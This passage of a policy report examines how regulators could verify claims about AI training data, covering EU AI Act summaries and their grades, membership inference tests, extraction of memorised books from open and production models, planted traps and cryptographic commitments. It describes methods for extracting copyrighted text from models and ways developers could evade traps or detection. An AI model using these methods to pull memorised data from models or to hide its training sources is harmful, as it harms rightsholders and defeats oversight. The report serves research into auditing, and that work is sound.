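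The law doesn't yet settle whether unlawful origins make the practice problems unlawful. If they do, a checker must examine the data behind the first model, and behind any model that wrote material for that one. If they don't, a developer could get around the law by using synthetic data derived from material it had no right to copy. A checker could start with the source of the synthetic data, which both the EU's template and China's data standard sometimes require developers to identify.

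### Which words a regulator can test

The legal words cover claims that call for very different checks. The table assumes that the checker already has the whole dataset:

| Claim | Who or what can decide it | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| No known abuse images | A computer | Databases of fingerprints |
| No pages that robots.txt closed to the crawler | A computer | The date of each copy and archived robots.txt files |
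| Faithful copies | A computer | The original sources |
| Valid licences | People | The full terms and evidence of who owned the work |
| Lawful under a research exception or fair use | A court, in disputed cases | The purpose and place of copying |
| Correct labels | People, with a computer to find suspicious ones | The instructions for labelling |
| True statements | People | Evidence, dates and context |
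| Representative data | Nobody, until a regulator defines it; then a computer | A population, a list of groups, a permitted gap and each record's group |
| Unbiased data | Nobody, until a regulator defines it; then mostly a computer | A fairness measure, a permitted gap and a definition of "qualified" or its equivalent |
| Diverse or objective data | Nobody, until a regulator defines it | A definition |

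A regulator can turn "diverse" into something a computer can count, as China did with its two-source minimum. But a developer can satisfy that rule with two very similar sources, so the number of sources is easier to verify than their diversity.

Choosing a measure of bias is also a political decision. The employer in the example would pass under one measure and fail under the other, and data could not show which measure is right. Once a regulator has chosen a measure, though, much of the work is counting. A later section describes secure hardware that could verify the count without revealing the records.

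## What do datasheets and published summaries prove?

Datasheets and published summaries prove that a developer made a statement about its data. If the statement is specific, someone may later be able to show that it was false, and the developer may be liable. But most of the summaries that companies have published under the EU AI Act are too vague to be proven false. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, has graded 64 of these summaries. Only six earned an A or A+ for transparency, and none of those came from the largest AI companies.

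### Four ways to document a dataset

A datasheet is a document in which the creators of a dataset answer a standard list of questions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers describe each component's performance in a datasheet. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, present similar information in short blocks for readers with different needs, such as engineers and lawyers.

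In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists the files in a dataset, where to download them and how the records are organised. It can also give each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of a file will almost certainly change its hash.

Lineage records come from the software that prepares the data. Each time a job runs, the software logs the time, the version of the code, the files it read and the files it wrote.

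Suppose a hospital publishes 10,000 chest X-rays. Its datasheet might state that two radiologists labelled each image and that the patients consented. A Croissant file would give the archive's address and hash. If a developer used the images, the developer's lineage records might show that a filter read all 10,000 on 3 March and kept 9,400.

An outsider could download the archive, compute the hash and count the images. This would confirm that the files are the ones the hospital described, but not that the patients consented or that any developer trained on the files. The lineage records come closest to showing what a developer trained on, especially if they also log the files each training job read, which would make them part of a training transcript. They are harder to fake than a datasheet because many entries have to agree. But the developer controls the software that writes the records,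 and outsiders rarely see them.

Voluntary documentation is also often missing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the Hugging Face website in which only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for a finished model. Where documentation exists, it may be wrong, as the audit of dataset licences found.

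### One summary, line by line

Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 is a real example of a completed form. The table takes seven of its statements and asks how an outsider could test them:

| Anthropic's statement | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The sources include Common Crawl | Whether a page is in the public archive, but not whether it survived Anthropic's filters |
| Anthropic's crawler gathered pages from March 2024 to July 2026 | Whether the crawler visited a site, if the owner kept server logs |
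| The data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text | Nothing |
| The languages include Basque and Breton | Whether the model can write them, which would suggest that it learned from some text in each |
| Anthropic trained on some user interactions | Whether a user's own settings allowed it, but not whether Anthropic used a particular chat |
| The sources include "acquired physical texts" | Whether a bookseller sold books to Anthropic, if the seller will talk |
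| Models that are not on the market generated some synthetic data | Nothing |

Outsiders could find support for several of these statements but would struggle to disprove any. Even server logs showing visits in 2023 wouldn't contradict the crawling dates, since Anthropic could have used those pages for other models.

A more testable entry would name the monthly Common Crawl archive that the developer used and the sites it removed. Researchers could then check whether a page is in that archive. If the model reproduced text found only on a removed site, that would cast doubt on the entry.

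### How 242 questions become a grade

Blankvoort and colleagues built a scoring system for the EU summaries from 242 metrics. Each metric covers one piece of information, such as the provider's name or a contact.

An evaluator gives each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable. Important questions, such as those about specific data sources, carry more weight. Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. The researchers average the results within each of eight sections, then across the sections. They leave out questions that don't apply but treat optional ones as mandatory, so a provider can lose points without breaking the law.

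In January 2026 they searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller providers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9 percent | 97.1 percent |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0 percent | 71.1 percent |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0 percent | 94.7 percent |
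| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5 percent | 86.0 percent |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3 percent | 24.5 percent |

Microsoft's document left out the questions on user data. Where it should have stated whether the company trained on public data, it read, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as an EU summary. Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish one.

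Readers may learn little from a summary with a high score. Bria AI scored 100 percent for transparency in every section on data sources because it reported using only licensed data, and the EU form requires very little information about licensed data. A photographer couldn't tell from the summary whether Bria had licensed her pictures. A low score can also result from filling in the form incorrectly. Hugging Face put information about the models that generated its synthetic data in the wrong field, and that section scored zero for usefulness.

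Small differences between the scores mean little. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. But the overall transparency figures are between one and six points lower than a plain average of the published section scores.

The researchers graded documents without comparing them with training records, so a provider that invented a detailed, consistent list of datasets could have scored as well as Apertus.

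### From five summaries to eighty

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the EU required, while Mistral didn't respond. By late August, OpenAI said it was publishing summaries to comply with the AI Act, Axios reported in *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

Many summaries appeared around the time the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reports mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness.

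None of the providers named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for the most-scraped domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers either, so site owners would not know which ones to block. Most providers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but did not give the version. Knowing the version would have narrowed down the pages they could have used.

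The wording was often evasive. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Google used one document for a family of models, even where their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, which often revealed important differences.

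The lab has since found 80 summaries, including ones from the Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. In August it had found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. It has yet to grade 16 of the 80, most of them for Microsoft models. Grades for the best-known developers remain low:

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
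| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| xAI | 2 | C and C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |

The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab found none. Google accounts for 14 of them. The list is preliminary, and some of the models may not need their own summary. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish a separate one.

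### What the Transparency Index adds

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than EU compliance, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired its data, three how it processed the data, and five the data's properties, such as size and languages. Some of the 20 data indicators are stricter than the EU form. One is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset from the company's description.

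Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect tougher criteria, because the researchers replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. Training data was among the most opaque topics in all three editions of the index. In 2025 companies tended to score poorly on disclosing both how they acquired their data and what its properties were.

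IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models as having no EU summary. A company can therefore be open about its data and still appear not to comply with the EU's summary requirement.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models, including data, possibly because business customers ask for documentation before they buy.

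Like the EU grades, the index measures disclosure, so a company could earn a point by naming five datasets it never used. One indicator, whether a third party has direct access to the data, comes closer to verification.

### What a statement is worth as evidence

Even an unverified statement can be informative if honest developers are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer trained on a library of pirated books. Suppose also that 90 percent of developers that avoided the library would sign a denial, and that 30 percent of those that used it would sign one too. Once the developer has signed, the chance that it avoided the library is

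0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent

If the risk of fines and whistleblowers led only 5 percent of guilty developers to sign a denial, the official's estimate that a developer who signed was innocent would rise to about 95 percent. These numbers are invented, but penalties do make a denial more informative because they make lying riskier. A statement that the data "may include" copyrighted books would leave the estimate at 50 percent if guilty and innocent developers were equally willing to make it.

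Documents also help inspectors decide where to look. SpeakLeash describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so someone investigating its earlier training would know to ask Mistral. Lineage records would give more precise leads. If a crawler stored 12 trillion tokens, filters removed 3 trillion, and the training jobs read 10 trillion, the developer either repeated some of the data or got a trillion tokens from somewhere else.

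Outsiders can also contradict a specific statement more easily than a vague one. If a company denied crawling the web, a former employee who knew otherwise could show that the denial was false, but would have little to contradict if the company had written only that it used publicly available data. Nobody audits the EU summaries, as Maynard notes in *EU AI Act training transparency*, but the Commission can act on complaints and on "qualified alerts" from its scientific panel, as Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains.

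### Why careful companies disclose less

Developers have commercial reasons to be vague. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) describes training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the industry's growing secrecy to competition. Competition is the strongest reason for withholding the exact mix of data and the filtering methods, which can take many expensive experiments to get right. It is a weaker reason for withholding the names of websites whose owners can already see the crawler in their logs.

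Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its LLaMA model that named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the sources. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. A company lawyer would have had good reason to recommend the vaguer description, though the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change.

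A company could lose far more money to copyright claims than to a fine for a vague summary. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one group of authors' claims for $1.5 billion in 2025. That is several times the maximum AI Act fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and the chance of any fine for a vague summary may be small. Such a company might reasonably decide to disclose as little as the Commission will accept.

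One purpose of the summaries is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so avoiding liability for unlawful copying is a poor reason for secrecy. But a developer that disclosed its sources could spend millions defending copying it believes was lawful, while a competitor that used the same books and disclosed nothing might avoid a lawsuit. In December 2025, the think tank Open Future suggested in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that providers were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary.

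The Commission could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same level of detail from every provider. Apertus shows that a provider can complete the form well, although, as a public research project that releases its models openly, it has fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google. Companies could also give the Commission their full lineage records in confidence and publish a shorter version. That would keep the details from competitors, but not necessarily from authors, who could still ask a court to order the developer to disclose them.

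## What can be learned from the finished model alone?

Tests on a finished model can sometimes prove that a developer used a particular text, but they can't prove that the developer didn't use it. The strongest evidence comes from long passages that the model reproduces word for word, or from random markers that the text's owner inserted before publishing it. For ordinary documents, the available statistical tests do little better than guessing on large language models, and outsiders have no reliable way to measure how often these tests wrongly indicate that a developer used a document.

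Unlike datasheets and summaries, these tests don't rely on the developer's account of its data. How much they reveal depends partly on whether the tester can see only the model's answers, the probabilities behind them, or the weights.

### How a membership test works

Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced it for machine learning as a privacy threat in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One of their examples was a hospital discharge dataset, where showing that a person's record is in the data reveals that the person was a patient.

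The simplest test uses the model's loss on a text, which measures how badly the model predicts it:

L(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text x, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 50 percent, the loss is 0.69. At 10 percent, it is 2.30. Training lowers the loss on the texts a developer uses, so an unusually low loss on a text suggests that the developer trained on it.

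But some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. A model may have a lower loss on a standard copyright notice that wasn't in its training data than on a poem it was trained on. To correct for this, testers can divide the loss by the compressed size of the text, because predictable text compresses well. They can also subtract the loss of another model, called a reference model, on the same text. Other tests use only the loss on the least expected tokens, or compare the text's loss with the loss on slightly altered versions.

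The likelihood-ratio test is stronger but much more expensive. The tester trains many reference models that resemble the target, some with the text and some without it, and records the loss of each model on the text. The tester then calculates

Λ = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x)

for the loss that the target model shows. Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in the models trained with the text and 2.2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.0, that result is about 7.4 times as likely if the developer used the text as if it did not.

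The tester chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of texts used in training that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen used text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

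### Results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public and comes with a set of held-out documents, so the researchers knew which documents were in the training data and which were not. On nearly every type of text, no test reached an AUC of 0.6. The exception was code from GitHub, where the best result was about 0.7.

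They give two main reasons. A developer typically uses each document about once among billions of others, so each leaves little trace. Unused documents also share a lot of wording with used ones. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles appeared in the training data.

Earlier studies reported better results, but many compared old texts with ones written after the model's training. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia articles, the AUC of the reference-model test on the largest Pythia model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The test was probably detecting the articles' age, since newer ones mention new events and terms.

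All five tests avoid training new models, so they may have failed only because they were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, and running the likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models at a time. When they trained in the usual way, going through the data once, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every size of model and was 0.55 for the largest. Going through the data ten times raised the AUC to about 0.8 for one model, but developers rarely repeat a whole corpus that often.

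Hayes and colleagues had close to ideal conditions for testing because they knew the pool from which the training data came and could train copies with the same design. A regulator testing a commercial model would need the developer's help to do either, and would have to pay for many large training runs.

The most careful comparison so far is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It covers 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion weights and fully public training data. Used and unused texts were matched by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Two tests reached the best AUC, 0.68. One of them, the simple correction for compressed size from 2021, scored 0.59 on pretraining data alone.

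The tests did much better on purpose-built maths problems. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the best five tests had an average AUC of 0.97 on the largest model. Shi and colleagues found similar results for other purpose-built problems but not for ordinary web pages about maths, and repetition in the training data did not explain the difference. Membership inference may therefore help to catch a developer that trained on a published exam and then advertised its model's score, even if it can't show whether a developer used a particular novel.

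### Why most flagged books would be unused

Suppose a regulator tests 100,000 books, of which the developer used 1,000. The test has a true positive rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent:

| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 990 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 98,010 |

Only 100 of the 1,090 flagged books, about 9 percent, were in the training data. The share is this low because there are 99 times as many unused books as used ones, so wrongly flagging just one unused book in a hundred still produces 990 false positives. For the regulator to be right about nine in ten flagged books, the test would need a false positive rate of about one in 9,000 at the same true positive rate.

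The results from Hayes and colleagues illustrate the same problem. In one of their experiments, half of the texts tested were in the training data, as were 713 of the 1,000 texts that scored highest. If only 1 percent of the tested texts had been in the training data, and the test had worked equally well, only about 2.4 percent of such high-scoring texts would have been in the training data.

If an author tests one book for a specific reason, such as a former employee's tip, the probability that the book was in the training data is already higher than 1 percent before the test, so a positive result is more likely to be correct. Interpreting that result still requires knowing the false positive rate.

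### Why nobody can measure the error rate afterwards

The false positive rate for a book is the chance that the test would flag it if the developer had trained the same model without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders can't establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it directly means retraining the model without the book, probably many times. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the code, and even the developer would find retraining prohibitively expensive.

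As a substitute, testers run the test on other texts that the developer can't have used and count how often it flags them. The first problem is that this measures one model's results on many texts, while the false positive rate for a particular text depends on the results of many possible models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a book on which half of all models trained without it would show a very low loss by chance, while every other unused text always has a high loss. The substitute would give a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for that book is 50 percent.

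The second problem is finding comparable texts. Articles published after training differ from earlier ones in topic and vocabulary, as Duan and colleagues showed. Poor matching can make a test look better or worse than it is. In *OLMo-Detect*, replacing matched maths web pages with unmatched ones raised one test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31.

A tester could instead compare articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, when topics have hardly changed. But this doesn't test whether the developer used older articles. If the developer copied the website a year before the official cutoff, none of the articles tested from just before the cutoff would be in the data, even if thousands of earlier ones were.

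A developer's lawyers could exploit these weaknesses. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe an auditor who presents a membership test to a judge. The company replies by showing that the test also flags many similar items that the company never trained on.

### Combining many weak signals

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes how an author with hundreds of articles can test them together for signs that a model was trained on them. The author supplies the published articles and similar texts that no outsider could have copied, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement body, then obtains the model's token probabilities and checks whether it predicts the published articles better than the unpublished texts.

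Averaging can make a very weak signal clear. Suppose training lowers the loss on a passage by d standard deviations. With n published and n unpublished passages, all independent of each other, the expected difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is

z = d × √(n/2)

If d is 0.2, a test on single passages has an AUC of only 0.56. With 1,000 passages of each kind, z is about 4.5, which chance alone would produce about four times in a million. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that membership tests work on language models only when the tester presents many documents at once.

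Averaging removes chance differences between the two groups, but not consistent ones. Authors polish their work before publishing it, and polished text may be easier to predict than a draft. If polishing also lowered the loss by 0.2 standard deviations, the test would produce the same result for a developer that had used none of the articles.

Zhang and colleagues also object that publishing a text affects what other texts say, and a developer may train on those instead. In their example, J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the published book better than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter.

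This objection is weaker for Mestre, the biologist in the Claude transcript dispute, because he hadn't published his drafts. He could compare documents his team shared with Claude to similar ones the team didn't share. But he would need many of each, with no other consistent difference between the two sets, and Anthropic would have to give an arbiter access to Claude's token probabilities.

### Markers planted before publication

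Zhang and colleagues accept a test based on random markers, because it has a false positive rate that anyone can calculate. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of a web page. After a developer releases a model, the newspaper computes the model's loss on the real number and on 999 other random numbers. If the developer never used the page or a copy of it, its model has no connection with the number the newspaper happened to draw, so the real number is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. The chance that it ranks among the k lowest losses out of N numbers is

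false positive rate = k/N

If the real number has the lowest loss of all 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is one in 1,000. The test doesn't require retraining the model, but the newspaper must prove that it drew the number at random and in advance, perhaps by depositing it with a notary. Otherwise it could test many numbers and then claim that the one with the lowest loss was its marker.

Even with a low false positive rate, the test can miss a developer that did use the page. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them from scratch. They could detect long sequences repeated many times, with an AUC of 0.75.

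Repeated traps are also more likely to be removed, since developers remove duplicates from their data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses using "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to survive this step. According to the paper, a developer who knows about traps and is determined to remove them could probably still do so.

Mestre could have tested Anthropic's denial if his team had put a random code in its documents before sharing them with Claude. But a code that appeared only a few times among trillions of tokens would probably leave no detectable trace in the model.

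Watermarks work in a similar way. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text will favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect the pattern when only 5 percent of the training text carries it. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 500 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published. Watermarks therefore look more useful for detecting whether a company fine-tuned its model on the output of a competitor's model.

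### Getting a model to recite a book

The other evidence Zhang and colleagues accept is a long passage that the model reproduces. A tester typically gives the model 50 tokens from a book and checks whether it continues with the next 50. A model is very unlikely to produce the right continuation by chance if a great many are plausible and the tester tries only a few prompts.

A tester with access to token probabilities can check for memorisation without having the model write the passage. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if the model gave each token a probability of 90 percent, a 50-token continuation would have a probability of only about 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰). A high probability for a whole passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

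Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used this method on 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They tested passages starting every ten characters in each book, and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent probability of generating it. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely, and it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

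As a control, the researchers also tested books published after Llama was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in the example they describe came close to the 0.1 percent threshold, so false positives are unlikely to explain the *Harry Potter* result.

Developers had trained several of the 14 models on Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta named in its LLaMA paper. The share of each book that testers could extract from three of them, counting passages with a probability of at least 1 percent, varied enormously:

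| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 percent | 0.3 percent |

A regulator who relied on extraction would conclude that Meta had used *Harry Potter* but would find almost no sign of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The same regulator would miss both books when testing Pythia.

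Commercial models can reproduce books too. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less of the book.

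GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show that it had memorised less. Searching only for exact copies can also miss memorised text. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), models can sometimes produce a nearly identical copy of a work even when testers can't extract an exact one.

### When a model completes text it wasn't trained on

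A developer accused of training on a text because its model can recite a passage from it might reply that models can complete texts that weren't in their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show that this is possible in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained the models again. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

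Most of these cases occurred because the data still contained nearly identical sequences or overlapping fragments, or because the sequence followed an obvious pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent.

A model that recites a long, distinctive passage from a novel must have learned it from some copy, or from pieces of one. But the copy could have been a quotation in a review, a fan website or a licensed edition. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Phi-4, which Microsoft hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages in one such book because they were well-known quotations, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction can therefore show that a developer used certain words, but not where it got them, and the source often determines whether the copying was lawful.

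Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that contained only short fragments of a text, and the resulting models could complete the whole text. A developer could cheat this way and truthfully report that a search of its data for long matching sequences had found nothing. A rule against using a text therefore has to define how much overlap counts as use.

Short passages create the opposite problem, because a model can predict them without having memorized them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 with passages from Wikipedia and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.5 percent of passages from its training data, but also for 1.8 percent of comparable passages that were not in that data. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably predictions rather than memorized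 text.

They propose running every extraction test on similar texts that the developer can't have used. If c of N such texts score at least as high as the suspected one, the tester reports

p = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 comparison texts scores as high as the tested text, p is 0.001. This limits the chance of a false accusation for one text, but a tester who checks 100,000 books still faces the base-rate problem.

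The method also depends on finding comparable texts, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult. This matters less for extraction than for membership inference. A small mismatch in style can't plausibly explain why a passage is billions of times more probable than any comparison text, but it could explain a difference in average loss of only a fifth of a standard deviation.

### What each kind of access allows

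Most users can see only the text that a commercial model writes. The tests above often need more:

| Access | What a tester can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ask the model to continue a passage | Refusals and filters can hide memorised text |
| Token probabilities | Calculate losses, rank markers, and measure how probable a passage is | The provider decides which version of the model answers |
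| Weights | Run all of these tests without filters, and fine-tune the model | Data that left no detectable trace remains hidden |

The difference between the first two rows is large. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book could, in some cases, be evidence of memorisation even when Llama 3.1 70B's probability of generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. A tester who could see only the model's text would almost certainly never obtain such a passage by asking for it repeatedly.

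Researchers have developed tests for whether a developer trained on a group of documents that need only the text the model produces. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of a dataset and measures how much its answers to the rest change, since they change more if the developer had already used the dataset. This works only if the provider lets customers fine-tune its model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers another method but excludes cases where the developer used less than half of the documents.

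Moving from token probabilities to weights adds less. None of the 18 tests in *OLMo-Detect* requires reading the weights, although some involve fine-tuning the model. The likelihood-ratio test requires reference models, which a tester can't build from the target's weights alone. Having the weights does stop a provider from adding filters or substituting another model during the test, as long as the regulator can confirm that the model the public uses has the same weights. Weights that the developer saved during training allow stronger memorisation tests, which a later section covers.

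The European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act. It could sensibly start by asking for token probabilities from an unfiltered version, which would allow most of these tests without requiring the provider to hand over its most valuable file, the model weights.

### Which claims the tests can support

The tests give very different answers for the four kinds of claim:

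| Claim | Can a test confirm it? | Can a test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: "we used this book" | Sometimes, through a long recitation or a planted marker | No |
| Exclusion: "we did not use this book" | No | Sometimes, by the same means |
| Property: "all our data is licensed" | No | Rarely, because the model may have learned the text from a licensed copy |
| Exhaustiveness: "this list is complete" | No | Sometimes, if the model recites a text found nowhere on the list |

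A clean result is weak evidence for a denial. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer used a particular book, and runs the test from the base-rate example. If the test doesn't flag the book, the chance that the developer used it is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) = 48 percent

The official has learned almost nothing, because the test would probably have missed the book anyway.

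Even a much better test could not show that a developer's list of training data is exhaustive. A tester has to name a text before testing for it, and nobody can name everything a developer might have left off the list. A developer that trained on 10 trillion declared tokens and another billion from a private archive could pass every test outsiders thought to run, because they wouldn't know what the archive contained.

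## Can cryptography bind a developer to a declared dataset?

Cryptography can already stop a developer from changing a declared dataset after a fixed date, and with few resources. The developer only has to publish a 32-byte code, whatever the size of the dataset. To show that it trained on that dataset and nothing else, the developer would need a zero-knowledge proof of training, which convinces a checker, without revealing the data or the weights, that the training was done as declared. Unlike a test on the finished model, such a proof would also rule out data that no outsider had thought to check for.

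Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for small models and for a limited form of fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest commercial models, a proof would probably cost hundreds of times as much as the training.

### Hashes and commitments

Developers compute hashes, like those in Croissant files, with a hash function such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Two files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. Finding one by trying files at random would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

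A developer can commit to a file by publishing its hash. The Delft master's thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) compares a commitment to a sealed envelope whose contents the receiver can't read and the sender can't swap later.

A plain hash is a leaky envelope if the contents are easy to guess. A competitor who suspects that a dataset contains a certain news article can hash the article and compare the codes. The remedy is to add a secret random number, called a nonce, before hashing, as Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, do for a model's weights:

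commitment = SHA-256(file, nonce)

To open the commitment, the developer reveals the file and the nonce, and anyone can recompute the hash.

### A Merkle tree over four documents

If a developer published one hash for its whole dataset, it would have to hand over all the data to prove that a single document was included. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each document separately and combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

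A toy hash function makes it possible to do this by hand. Let the numbers 12, 45, 7 and 30 stand for the contents of documents A, B, C and D. To hash a document, square its number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

| Document | Contents | Square | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 144 | 47 |
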